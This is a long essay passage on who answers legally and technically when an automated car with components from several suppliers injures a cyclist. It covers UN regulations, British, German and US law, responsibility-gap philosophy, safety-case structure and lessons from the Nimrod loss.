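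Each car must also carry a data storage system for automated driving, which keeps safety-related data for investigators. M must make the data retrievable in standard formats and supply the information needed to interpret it. The final changes to GTR 26 require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These images would probably show the pothole and the swerve, but they would not show which four paths R's layer had approved, or that staying behind the bicycle was one of them.

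CLEPA objects that excessive data requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. That is a fair objection to storing hours of video, but a log of the six paths and whether R approved each one takes up very little space.

Official guidance on all these duties reached WP.29 in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It offers explanations and examples, and the May draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, was meant to add no obligations. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision on how to assess them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. An authority could therefore accept that M has a duty but have no agreed way to check whether M has met it.

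### What this means for R and L

The duties fall on M because GTR 26, as AUTOCRYPT quotes it, treats an ADS as "the collective hardware and software" that does the driving. Neither R's layer nor L's component can drive a car by itself, so only the combination is an ADS, and the manufacturer has to show that the combination is safe.

The rules still affect R and L. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the duties on safety management and the safety case extend through the supply chain to software developers and service providers. M cannot write a convincing safety case about components it is not allowed to inspect, so it has a strong reason to demand test results, documentation and access before it signs a contract. If M bought sealed units without asking for any of these, the authority can reasonably blame M for the resulting gaps.

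Another late change to GTR 26 does require M to describe how the ADS responds to failures, including any fallback, redundancy or use of diverse systems. This description would reveal a shared perception fault, for example, if M admits that both layers depend on the same sensor software. It might not reveal the problem in the cyclist's accident, since no component failed. M would have to include the mismatch between its suppliers in the safety case on its own initiative.

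It is also not always obvious which company is the manufacturer. In January 2026, Japan submitted a paper on the meaning of "manufacturer" for the guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The manufacturer is easy to identify in M's case, but harder when a technology company supplies a complete driving system and a carmaker installs it.

As one solution, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency proposed in October 2026 that regulators approve the ADS as a "separate technical unit". Regulators already do this for some equipment, and the British paper cites lighting, tyres, glazing and fuel systems, where separate approvals divide responsibility between the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer. A supplier could then have its driving system audited once instead of repeating the whole assessment for every car model.

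According to the same paper, the requirements are hard to split between the two companies, one company may withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility may become unclear. The paper suggests sharing the safety management requirements and validating the system in actual vehicles.

Separate approval would suit a company that sells a complete driver, but it would do little for R and L. An authority can learn most of what it needs to know about a headlamp by measuring its brightness on a bench. Testing R's layer alone could show that the layer rejects every gap under 1.5 metres, but not whether the car is safe, because that depends on what L's component does with the remaining gaps.

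People as well as companies can share the task. The new rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from features that do not. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed requiring the ADS to keep the vehicle under safe control until a handover is complete. This requirement would make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that its system had already handed over to the driver.

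### Unfinished rules on AI

Neither text prescribes a technology, so M may use written rules, learned components or both. But the framework assumes that the driving software will not keep learning inside the car. Sandhu and colleagues call this a prohibition, which is stronger than an assumption. The supplier and carmaker associations CLEPA and OICA asked in December 2025 for the draft's statement on AI to be clarified, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). Whether it is an assumption or a prohibition, it helps investigators, because if L's component has not changed since the accident, they can give it the same scene and the same four paths and see whether it overtakes again.

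WP.29 also has an informal working group on AI, which is writing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems. The June 2026 *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* (GlobalAutoRegs) identifies seven risks that run through a system's whole life, including poor documentation and traceability, weak governance and processes that drift over time. It also covers risks in specification, training, data, testing and monitoring, and gives examples of how to manage them. Documentation and traceability are where L would struggle to account for its component's choice.

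The document is unfinished. At a June 2026 meeting in London, the group narrowed its use cases to driving functions and asked for another year so that it could submit a formal document to WP.29 in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*.

The Netherlands has proposed a different approach, an "AI management system" that would regulate companies' internal processes for developing AI. It would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, without requiring product-specific AI tests or new approvals for model updates. This could let regulators see work like L's, which they cannot see by testing the finished car. The risk is that an update could change how the car drives. If L retrained its component to make faster progress through town, the car might overtake where it used to wait, even though R's layer and every written limit stayed the same.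 The change-control process would have to catch this, because the update would not need a new approval.

Japan raised the harder case of end-to-end systems in an October 2026 paper. It accepts that these systems respond flexibly and can cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But outsiders can see little of how the systems decide, may be unable to reproduce a decision, and have difficulty tracing an accident to its root cause. Japan wants experts to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then draft amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this topic and the assessment of the competent and careful driver are both on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

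M's car has an advantage over an end-to-end system here, because R's layer can record what it rejected and why. But Japan's concerns apply almost unchanged to the car's choice among the four approved paths. Special requirements limited to single-model systems would not cover a learned component that makes the final decision in a hybrid pipeline.

### Approval does not settle civil liability

A type-approval certificate shows that an authority accepted M's evidence before the car went on sale, not that the car drove properly on the day of the accident. Domestic law, not the certificate, decides who owes the cyclist €900,000. In Canada, for example, Sandhu and colleagues expect provinces and territories to deal with liability and insurance as part of putting the framework into practice. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation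 of motoring organisations, urged regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear, which the two UN texts cannot do alone.

The UN rules do provide another kind of remedy, since vehicles must support remote termination, which disables their automated features until authorisation is restored. This could stop automated driving across a whole fleet of M's cars, including the use of R's layer and L's component, and protect other cyclists. The injured cyclist still needs a claim under national law. M's safety case and recorded data may help prove that claim, and the effect of any breach of the safety rules will depend on the applicable liability law.

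## National laws that name who answers for the driving

Under ordinary fault rules, the cyclist cannot claim until somebody works out whether R's limit, L's choice or M's instructions caused the accident, and most of the evidence is in the companies' own logs. Some countries avoid this problem with laws that name, before any accident, a person or company that answers for how the car drives, whichever layer turns out to be faulty. The cyclist can then claim even if the companies are still arguing about which layer was at fault.

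### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a detailed scheme of this kind. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must always have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping it up to that standard. A public register will list the entity, so the cyclist's lawyer could look it up.

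The Act leaves open whether the carmaker or a software company takes this role. In the example it would probably be M, which would have to be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that opened in December 2025, says that the entity needs money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, deal with the regulator and pay any penalties. M might use a bank balance, an overdraft or an insurance policy to prove that it has enough.

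M would then answer for every "traffic infraction", meaning anything the car does while driving itself that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The test assumes that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind. This makes little difference for careless driving, which British law defines as driving that falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. If a person who overtook the cyclist beside the pothole would have been driving carelessly, M's car has committed an infraction, even if it left the legal 1.5 metres.

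After an infraction, the transport secretary can order M to prevent similar ones, fine M, or make M compensate road users for their losses and for "inconvenience or annoyance". The secretary can also withdraw the car's authorisation, or suspend it on suspicion while investigating. M avoids the order, fine and compensation if the infraction was wholly due to a breach by the licensed operator, a separate company that oversees journeys with no responsible person in the car. Parliament made no such exception for component suppliers, so M cannot avoid them by proving that R or L was at fault.

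The harshest penalties are for hiding information. If M had to give the government its test results and left out the report about near misses with swerving cyclists, that would be an offence carrying up to five years in prison for an individual. The maximum rises to 14 years if the report would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. M can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions, which it might manage if R had run the tests and never passed on the report.

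Investigators have less power over the suppliers, R and L, than over M. The government can demand documents from M and get a warrant to search premises M uses, but these powers do not extend to a supplier's own offices. A supplier still commits an offence if it destroys or suppresses safety information that M has to provide, intending to keep the accurate version from the government. A supplier that only fails to mention a bad test result would be difficult to prosecute under this rule.

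The operator's task is to detect and respond to problems during a journey, such as a breakdown or a passenger in trouble. It may hire other companies to do the work but keeps ultimate legal responsibility, according to the UK government. When a car is stuck, the operator's staff may suggest a path, but the government expects the ADS to keep final responsibility for the driving, so the entity would normally still answer for it.

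### The person in the driving seat

Some authorised cars will need a person who can take over. While such a car drives itself, that person is the "user-in-charge", and the UK Parliament gave them immunity from offences that arise from how the car is driven. They have to stay awake and in the driving seat, but do not have to watch the road. They may use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone.

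If M's car hits the cyclist while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no driving offence. If the car starts the overtake and returns control half a second before the impact, the user-in-charge is still immune unless their own driving in that half-second fell below the standard expected of a careful and competent driver.

The immunity has limits:

- It ends when the car has properly asked the person to take over and the time allowed for this has run out. An exception applies if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with a person who did not respond.
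- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking once the person has chosen to leave the car.
- It does not apply if the person deliberately interfered with the car's equipment to make it drive itself outside its permitted conditions.

Users-in-charge also keep a driver's other duties, such as holding a licence and staying sober. To rely on the immunity in court, they have to prove that the car was driving itself and that the time for taking over had not run out. If the log is missing or unreadable, a court could therefore convict somebody who was entitled to be looking at the screen. The Act does not specify how long the handover must last, while the UN rules for automated lane keeping require at least ten seconds.

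### The insurer pays first

None of this guarantees the cyclist €900,000. The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the car's insurer liable for compensation when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that any component was defective. The insurer also has to pay an insured person who was hurt in the car, whereas ordinary compulsory insurance covers harm the driver causes to other people.

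The cyclist's own conduct can reduce what the insurer pays. If a court decides the cyclist was 20% to blame for swerving without looking, the insurer pays €720,000. For this calculation, the court treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault.

Once the insurer and the cyclist have settled the amount, the insurer can claim against anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist. That could be M under product liability law, or another driver. The insurer has to prove this claim in the ordinary way, so it, rather than the cyclist, now has to show which layer failed. It is better placed to do so because it can hire experts and may see similar accidents in other claims.

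The insurer's duty has been in force since 21 April 2021, but Parliament's original wording applies it only to cars on an official list of self-driving vehicles. The rest of the British scheme is not ready, and the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood told Parliament that the statement would come before it in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

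As of December 2026, therefore, no car in Britain has an authorised self-driving entity. Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026) reports that companies are already testing self-driving vehicles there and that the government launched a pilot programme in May 2026. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that, as of October, no city in Europe had a fully autonomous passenger service, but some companies hoped to start one in London before the end of the year.

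It is also unclear how closely M would have to supervise its suppliers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the safety principles to cover the supply chain. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the draft principles, the UK government replies that many such issues would be better addressed in other parts of the framework. It has yet to consult on the details of authorisation.

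### Germany and the United States

Germany's Road Traffic Act divides responsibility among three parties. The keeper, usually the owner, is liable without fault when the vehicle's operation injures someone, unless the cause was force majeure. This rule is much older than automated driving. German lawmakers raised the cap on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million for accidents caused by automated driving functions. The cyclist could therefore claim the whole €900,000 from the keeper without mentioning R or L. The keeper must carry insurance.

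For driverless vehicles, the keeper must also provide a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely. The manufacturer must, among other duties, assess the risks and prove that the electronics are secure against attack. When the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a fallen bicycle, it has to propose a manoeuvre and wait for the supervisor to approve it. This reverses the arrangement in M's car, because software proposes and a person approves. If the approved manoeuvre hurts somebody, the supervisor will be an obvious person to blame, although the software chose what to propose and supplied the data for judging it.

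In the United States, each state decides who receives a traffic citation. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. Florida's 2019 law treats the system itself as the operator, but software cannot pay a fine.

California long had no good way to hold anyone responsible for a driverless car's traffic violations, because police had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, the California Legislature's *AB 1777* has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice lists the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate. According to the motoring site Wheelfront, the manufacturer must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for serious violations.

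The notice carries no fine, but the DMV investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. The wider rules, announced in April in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also let the department limit a manufacturer's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Wheelfront criticises the lack of an immediate financial penalty. But a company with a thousand robotaxis would probably fear a limit on its fleet much more than a fine of a few hundred dollars per offence, though neither would compensate the cyclist.

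The US Congress has not passed a law that settles who answers for the driving. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when a new Congress convenes in January 2027.

### The computer driver's duty of care

Widen, a law professor, and Koopman propose in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) and related work that American state legislatures help victims by recognising a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer driver were negligent, the manufacturer would pay.

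The cyclist would describe what the car did, and the court would ask whether a careful person would have overtaken beside that pothole. In a design-defect claim, the cyclist might instead need experts to study L's training data and suggest a better design. Juries already decide whether people drove carelessly, so they could judge the car's driving the same way without learning how a neural network works.

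Widen and Koopman's proposal, like the British test for traffic infractions, judges the car's behaviour as if a person had been driving, but it leads to damages rather than action by a regulator. The cyclist would also have to prove bad driving, which Britain's insurance rule does not require.

One objection is that a human standard may be too lenient for a machine that can look in every direction at once. If the cyclist had swerved too fast for any person to react but not too fast for M's car, a human standard might excuse the car. Widen and Koopman would keep product liability alongside negligence, so the cyclist could still argue that the car was defective.

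### Is it fair to name one party?

Naming a single party gives victims certainty, and it also gives that party a stronger incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose software that allows for swerves would cost €300,000 to develop, and without it there is a 50% chance of one accident like the cyclist's. The expected loss is €450,000, so a company that bears all of it has good reason to pay for the software. If R, L and M each expect to bear a third, each would save only €150,000, and none of them would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, but one of them would first have to notice the problem, and only M sees both suppliers' specifications.

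Economists and lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the cheapest cost avoider. M fits this description for the cyclist's accident because it could have changed what it asked R and L to do. The principle can also favour naming a party other than the integrator. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin uses it to argue that developers should build in ways to interpret their models, because this costs less than having every user supervise a black box. On that reasoning, L should bear some of the loss when nobody can explain its component's choice.

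Naming M can also hide a supplier's fault. If R sold the same layer to four other carmakers, an order to M would require changes only to the cars M is responsible for, and the layer might go on approving the same overtakes in the other four companies' cars. The UK Parliament requires the government to investigate the causes of such incidents, so officials could trace the fault to R and warn the other carmakers. But that depends on somebody asking which layer failed, which the legal case against M does not require.

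The arrangement could also place too much responsibility on M, particularly if M is a small company that bought sealed components from much larger ones. Financial requirements and insurance protect the cyclist if M fails, but whether the result is fair to M depends largely on its claims against its suppliers. On balance, the case for naming one party is strong, because M could refuse to buy a component it cannot inspect, while the cyclist had no say in any of it.

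Without such a law, the person nearest to an accident may become a liability sink. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the operators shared control with automated systems that gave them confusing information. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the people inside, because blaming someone who had limited control protects the technology's reputation. The prosecution of Uber's safety driver fits this pattern, though two famous accidents are not enough to establish how often it occurs.

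The nearest human is often a poor safeguard too. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one, even though they had already seen it malfunction. Britain's immunity protects users-in-charge from blame for failing at this kind of supervision, at least until the time allowed for taking over runs out.

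### The responsibility gap

Even if the law names M as the party who answers, perhaps nobody deserves the blame. *The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully do either, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of its actions, and that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

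Burton and colleagues distinguish this problem from a "liability gap", in which the victim bears the loss. A law can close that gap by making an insurer pay, even if nobody is to blame.

One reply philosophers have given to Matthias is that blame requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact event. M could not have predicted that L's component would overtake this cyclist on this street, but it could easily have predicted that cyclists swerve round potholes and that a component told to find the quickest option would sometimes pass too close. This reply works well for the example because M's mistake was in its instructions.

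Champagne and Tonkens (2015), writing about military robots, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, even for actions that person did not cause. An authorised self-driving entity does something similar. But agreeing to answer for something does not make a person guilty of it. Punishing M would satisfy the agreement even if M had done nothing wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, concerning blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. They say these gaps can also arise with systems that do not learn. R's layer is an example, since the same accident could happen if both suppliers had written ordinary rules and left a task between them unassigned. Tigard (2021) goes further and denies that technology creates any gap, arguing that people can adapt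 how they hold one another responsible.

Matthias's claim is too broad for most accidents of this kind, but a narrower version holds. Suppose M had asked for a swerve allowance, R and L had provided one, and all three had tested it thoroughly, but an odd pattern of shadows still led L's component to overtake, a failure that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody would be to blame for that choice. In Britain, the insurer would still pay the cyclist, and M would still have to answer to the government and try to prevent a repeat.

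## Dividing the safety case between the layers

A law that names M gives the cyclist somebody to claim against, but it does not help M's engineers notice before the accident that nobody allowed for a swerve. A safety case can help them do that. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and the UN rules will require M to have one anyway. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters long before automated driving, such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

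### Claims, owners and evidence

The argument is a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top and narrower claims supporting it. Engineers keep splitting claims until they can attach evidence to each one. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this explanation the bridge between the evidence and the claim.

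The top claim needs careful wording. In Hawkins's example, an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and separate notes define which pump this means, what counts as routine use and how safe is adequate. M would have to specify the software versions, the streets and weather, and the standard of safety, such as that of a competent and careful driver. Its tree for the cyclist example might look like this, with claims 2 to 6 supporting claim 1:

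| Claim | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car is acceptably safe around cyclists on town streets | M's head of safety | Claims 2 to 6 |
| 2. Positions and speeds are right to within the stated error | M's perception lead | Comparison with measured positions on a test track |
| 3. The planner always offers at least one safe path | M's planning lead | Simulation, including blocked roads |
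| 4. The rule layer approves no path that breaks a coded limit | R's safety manager | Code review, and tests with gaps of 1.49 and 1.50 metres |
| 5. The learned component picks the quickest comfortable path on the approved list | L's safety manager | Comparison of its picks with the other approved paths |
| 6. Every approved option is safe to choose | Nobody | None |

Claims 2 to 5 can all be true of a car that hits the cyclist. Claim 6 is easy to overlook because R's claim seems to cover the same thing, and because L's safety case includes claim 6 only as an assumption. Engineers usually draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which puts assumptions in boxes beside the claims and doesn't require evidence for them. If M only combines its suppliers' safety cases, claim 6 will remain an assumption, so M has to turn it into a claim and assign it an owner.

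R could take responsibility for claim 6 if M told it to leave room for a swerve. A cyclist who moves 2 metres sideways needs a gap of more than 2 metres, so the car would spend more time waiting behind bicycles. M could instead tell L that "approved" only means "legal". Claim 6 would then be unnecessary, but L would need a much stronger claim 5, that its component chooses as a careful driver would. M could also keep claim 6 and test it itself. I would choose this option because only M can run all the parts together.

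Claim 6 covers options that L's component may never pick, so M's testers would have to override the component in simulation and drive every approved path in turn, with cyclists who sometimes swerve. Testing 1,000 scenes with four approved paths each would take 4,000 runs.

Somebody also has to show that the simulated cyclists swerve as real ones do. Hawkins calls this a confidence argument, meaning a reason to trust the evidence, and separates it from the risk argument, which explains how the design controls the danger. Safety cases that mix the two tend to be long-winded, and readers lose sight of the risk. Hawkins adds a separate operational argument about how people use and maintain the system. M's operational argument could cover who reads near-miss reports.

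### One safety case or several

R, L and M could each write a separate safety case. Commercial aviation does something similar. The manufacturer argues that the aircraft's design is safe, the maintenance organisation argues that its upkeep is safe, and the airline argues that it operates the aircraft safely. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, this works because commercial flying has a clearly defined, stable and well-understood setting.

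Military flying is more varied, so the manual gives each safety case a single owner at every stage. The official who buys the aircraft owns the case first and later hands it to the person responsible for operating the aircraft. If two organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each owns a separate case. Both must describe where their work meets, what evidence they take from each other and how they will pass on warnings.

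A town street is more like the military setting than the commercial one, so it favours a single safety case owned by M, with sections written by R and L. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, published by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, divides the work between the learned computation, the checks around it and the whole vehicle. At the first level engineers mainly try to prevent faults, and at the second they try to tolerate them. At the vehicle level they define what behaviour is acceptably safe. M is responsible for that definition, but never wrote one for swerving cyclists. The Club admits that its objectives are based more on theory than on practical experience.

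### What each standard adds

ISO 26262 mainly deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory error that changes R's limit from 1.5 metres to 0.5. Nothing malfunctioned in the cyclist's accident, but the standard also requires a customer and its supplier to agree in writing who will do which safety work, and M could use that agreement to assign claim 6.

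ISO 21448 fits the accident better. It covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, as well as harm from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations. A legal gap beside a pothole is one such condition.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these two standards are not enough for cars at Level 3 and above, partly because learned components behave probabilistically. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses those components directly and covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. The learned layer's safety case could base its claims on the safety-related properties the document describes, but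 it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. A second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, would have set general requirements, but ISO abandoned the proposal in March 2026.

ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating the whole ADS. Claim 1 also concerns the whole ADS, because M has to show that its parts are safe in combination.

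UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. It first applied to vehicles that need no human supervision, and its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard gives engineers long lists of prompts, or topics to consider in the safety case. According to the scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add items of their own. M could therefore work through every prompt and still have to think of the pothole on its own.

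AMLAS, published in 2021 by Hawkins and other researchers at the University of York, is a method for L's part of the tree. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving the component's safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. The requirements have to come from the needs of the whole vehicle, so L would have to ask M what a safe choice is. If M answered "the quickest comfortable one", L could carry out the remaining stages perfectly and produce excellent evidence that the component meets the wrong requirement.

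### Modelling who holds which task

Companies often record responsibility in a table that lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each large task. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues consider such tables too coarse for the supply chains behind learned components. They instead draw a diagram that links people, organisations and AI systems to their tasks and to what those tasks produce, such as a warning or a training database.

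The engineers then go through the diagram with a set of guidewords. They ask whether a task could be missing, late, incorrect, only partly done, duplicated, given to the wrong party or given to someone already overloaded. For each problem, they work out what harm could follow and who would have to answer for it. In these diagrams, an AI system can cause harm, but only people and organisations can owe an explanation.

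The York team applied the method to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Each time, it lost the record of her path, so it could not predict where she was going and warned the driver too late. Working back from the late warning, the team found that Uber had not analysed the risks of its experimental system well enough to give the software adequate safety requirements. Uber had also deactivated an automatic braking system, done little to monitor whether its driver was paying attention, and failed to build a good safety culture, and government oversight was weak.

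These shortfalls left more of the risk with the driver, the only party to face criminal liability. Ryan and colleagues list Uber's liability for all four of its shortfalls as "not tested", and the company settled the family's civil claim. A diagram drawn before the crash might have shown how much depended on one person watching the road. But the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, so their case study cannot show that engineers would have found these problems in advance.

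The labels also depend on judgement. In their 2023 version, Ryan and colleagues labelled Uber's poor risk analysis only as a cause of the crash, because pressure to deliver may have meant it was not voluntary. In the newer version, they consider the same facts but hold Uber answerable for the analysis and treat the pressure as an explanation that individual staff might give.

In their second example, the team was still developing a tool to predict complications in patients with type 2 diabetes when it found about 20 times as many records for patients from less deprived backgrounds as for those from more deprived ones. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with 5% for the other. No clinic had the task of collecting good training data, because staff kept the records to treat patients. The team therefore added the task of compensating for the bias and assigned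 it to the AI developer, which had the skills to do it.

M needs to do the same with claim 6. The York method makes this kind of gap easier to see, though nobody has yet tested the method in a formal study with industry safety engineers or on a real system's safety case.

### Who owns the claim of independence

M might add another check after L's component makes its choice. This seems to offer a big improvement. Suppose the component proposes a dangerous manoeuvre 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of them. If the two fail independently, a dangerous manoeuvre gets through 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in 10 million hours.

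Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous proposals come from a perception error that also blinds the checker. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats both safeguards. If $p$ is the rate of dangerous proposals, $s$ the share that comes from the common error and $m$ the checker's miss rate for the rest, the combined rate is:

$$p\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,] = 10^{-4} \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

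That is eleven times what the rate would be if the failures were independent. For a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 300 hours a year, it means about 33 dangerous manoeuvres a year instead of 3.

Improving the checker's rules so that it missed only one in 10,000 of the other proposals would lower the rate only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Halving the share of common errors to 0.5% would lower it to 0.6 × 10⁻⁶. M would therefore do better to spend its money on separate sensors for the checker than on improving its rules.

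The suppliers' figures can both be correct while M's result is wrong. If the checker's supplier tests it with accurate positions, one in 1,000 is a fair measure of its rules, but the tests leave out the perception errors that matter here. M has to be responsible for the independence claim, because it decides what information each component receives. R and L should still provide evidence for it, such as where their training data came from and what they assume about cyclists. For faults, ISO 26262 similarly lets engineers split a demanding safety requirement between two components only if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent.

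Proving independence on the road would take years. To be 95% confident that the common share is below 1%, M would need to see about 300 dangerous proposals with no common error among them. At one proposal per 10,000 hours, that is 3 million hours of driving, or about eight years for 100 test cars running ten hours a day. A much faster test is to move the bicycle half a metre in the perception data and see whether the checker notices. This shows what would happen after such an error, but not how often the error occurs.

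Separate sensors do not guarantee independence either. Two systems with different cameras can still learn from the same recordings or perform poorly in the same fog. They can also share an assumption, as M's new checker and R's layer would if both predicted that cyclists would keep going straight.

### How safety cases fail

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, a danger dating from design changes decades earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

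The aircraft had a safety case, which three organisations had worked on. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what each did. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "open", including the fatal fire hazard, and 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

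Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees this kind of confirmation bias as a wider problem with safety cases, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave makes a similar point about GSN diagrams in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), saying that their top box already contains the desired answer. M's engineers could make the same mistake by treating millions of kilometres without a cyclist accident as proof of claim 6, when few of those kilometres may have included a swerve.

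Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. The Nimrod's took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, yet hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. Haddon-Cave complains of documents that consultants padded to justify their invoices, and of audits that checked the process but not the quality of the argument. In M's case, an auditor could confirm that both suppliers had submitted every form and never notice that claim 6 had no owner.

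Evidence can also become outdated, especially for learned components. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update outside the system owner's control, so engineers cannot freeze the version they tested. Suppose L retrains its component and the share of dangerous proposals that also fool the checker rises from 1% to 3%. The rate of dangerous manoeuvres rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, even if L's component makes dangerous proposals no more often than before and the checker has not changed.

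M can limit the damage by attaching a software version to each piece of evidence and requiring L to give notice of every update. How M words its claims also matters. If M has shown only that the option L's component picks is safe, it has to repeat the tests whenever L retrains, whereas results showing that every approved option is safe still hold because they don't depend on L's choice. The 4,000 simulation runs could therefore be cheaper in the long term than a smaller test.

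Defenders of safety cases accept most of these criticisms but blame the way people write the cases. Hawkins thinks engineers need a better process rather than new diagrams or software. After adding each level of claims, they should ask what could make those claims false and deal with the answers before continuing. They should also get independent reviews and update the case when the system changes. For claim 6, engineers would have to ask when an approved overtake could hurt a cyclist, and a swerve would be among most people's first answers.

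Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming the military ones "risk cases", keeping them short and bringing them in-house, and giving a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. M could follow this advice by writing claims 1 and 6 itself and asking its test drivers what cyclists actually do. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guidance for inspectors.

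The Nimrod case supports the defenders fairly well, because the fatal hazard was on BAE's list. The method had brought it to people's attention, and they failed to deal with it. But one accident cannot show that good safety cases generally make systems safer than other methods would. *Safety Cases* treats this as an open research problem and asks what kinds of studies could measure whether safety cases work.

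### What a signature means

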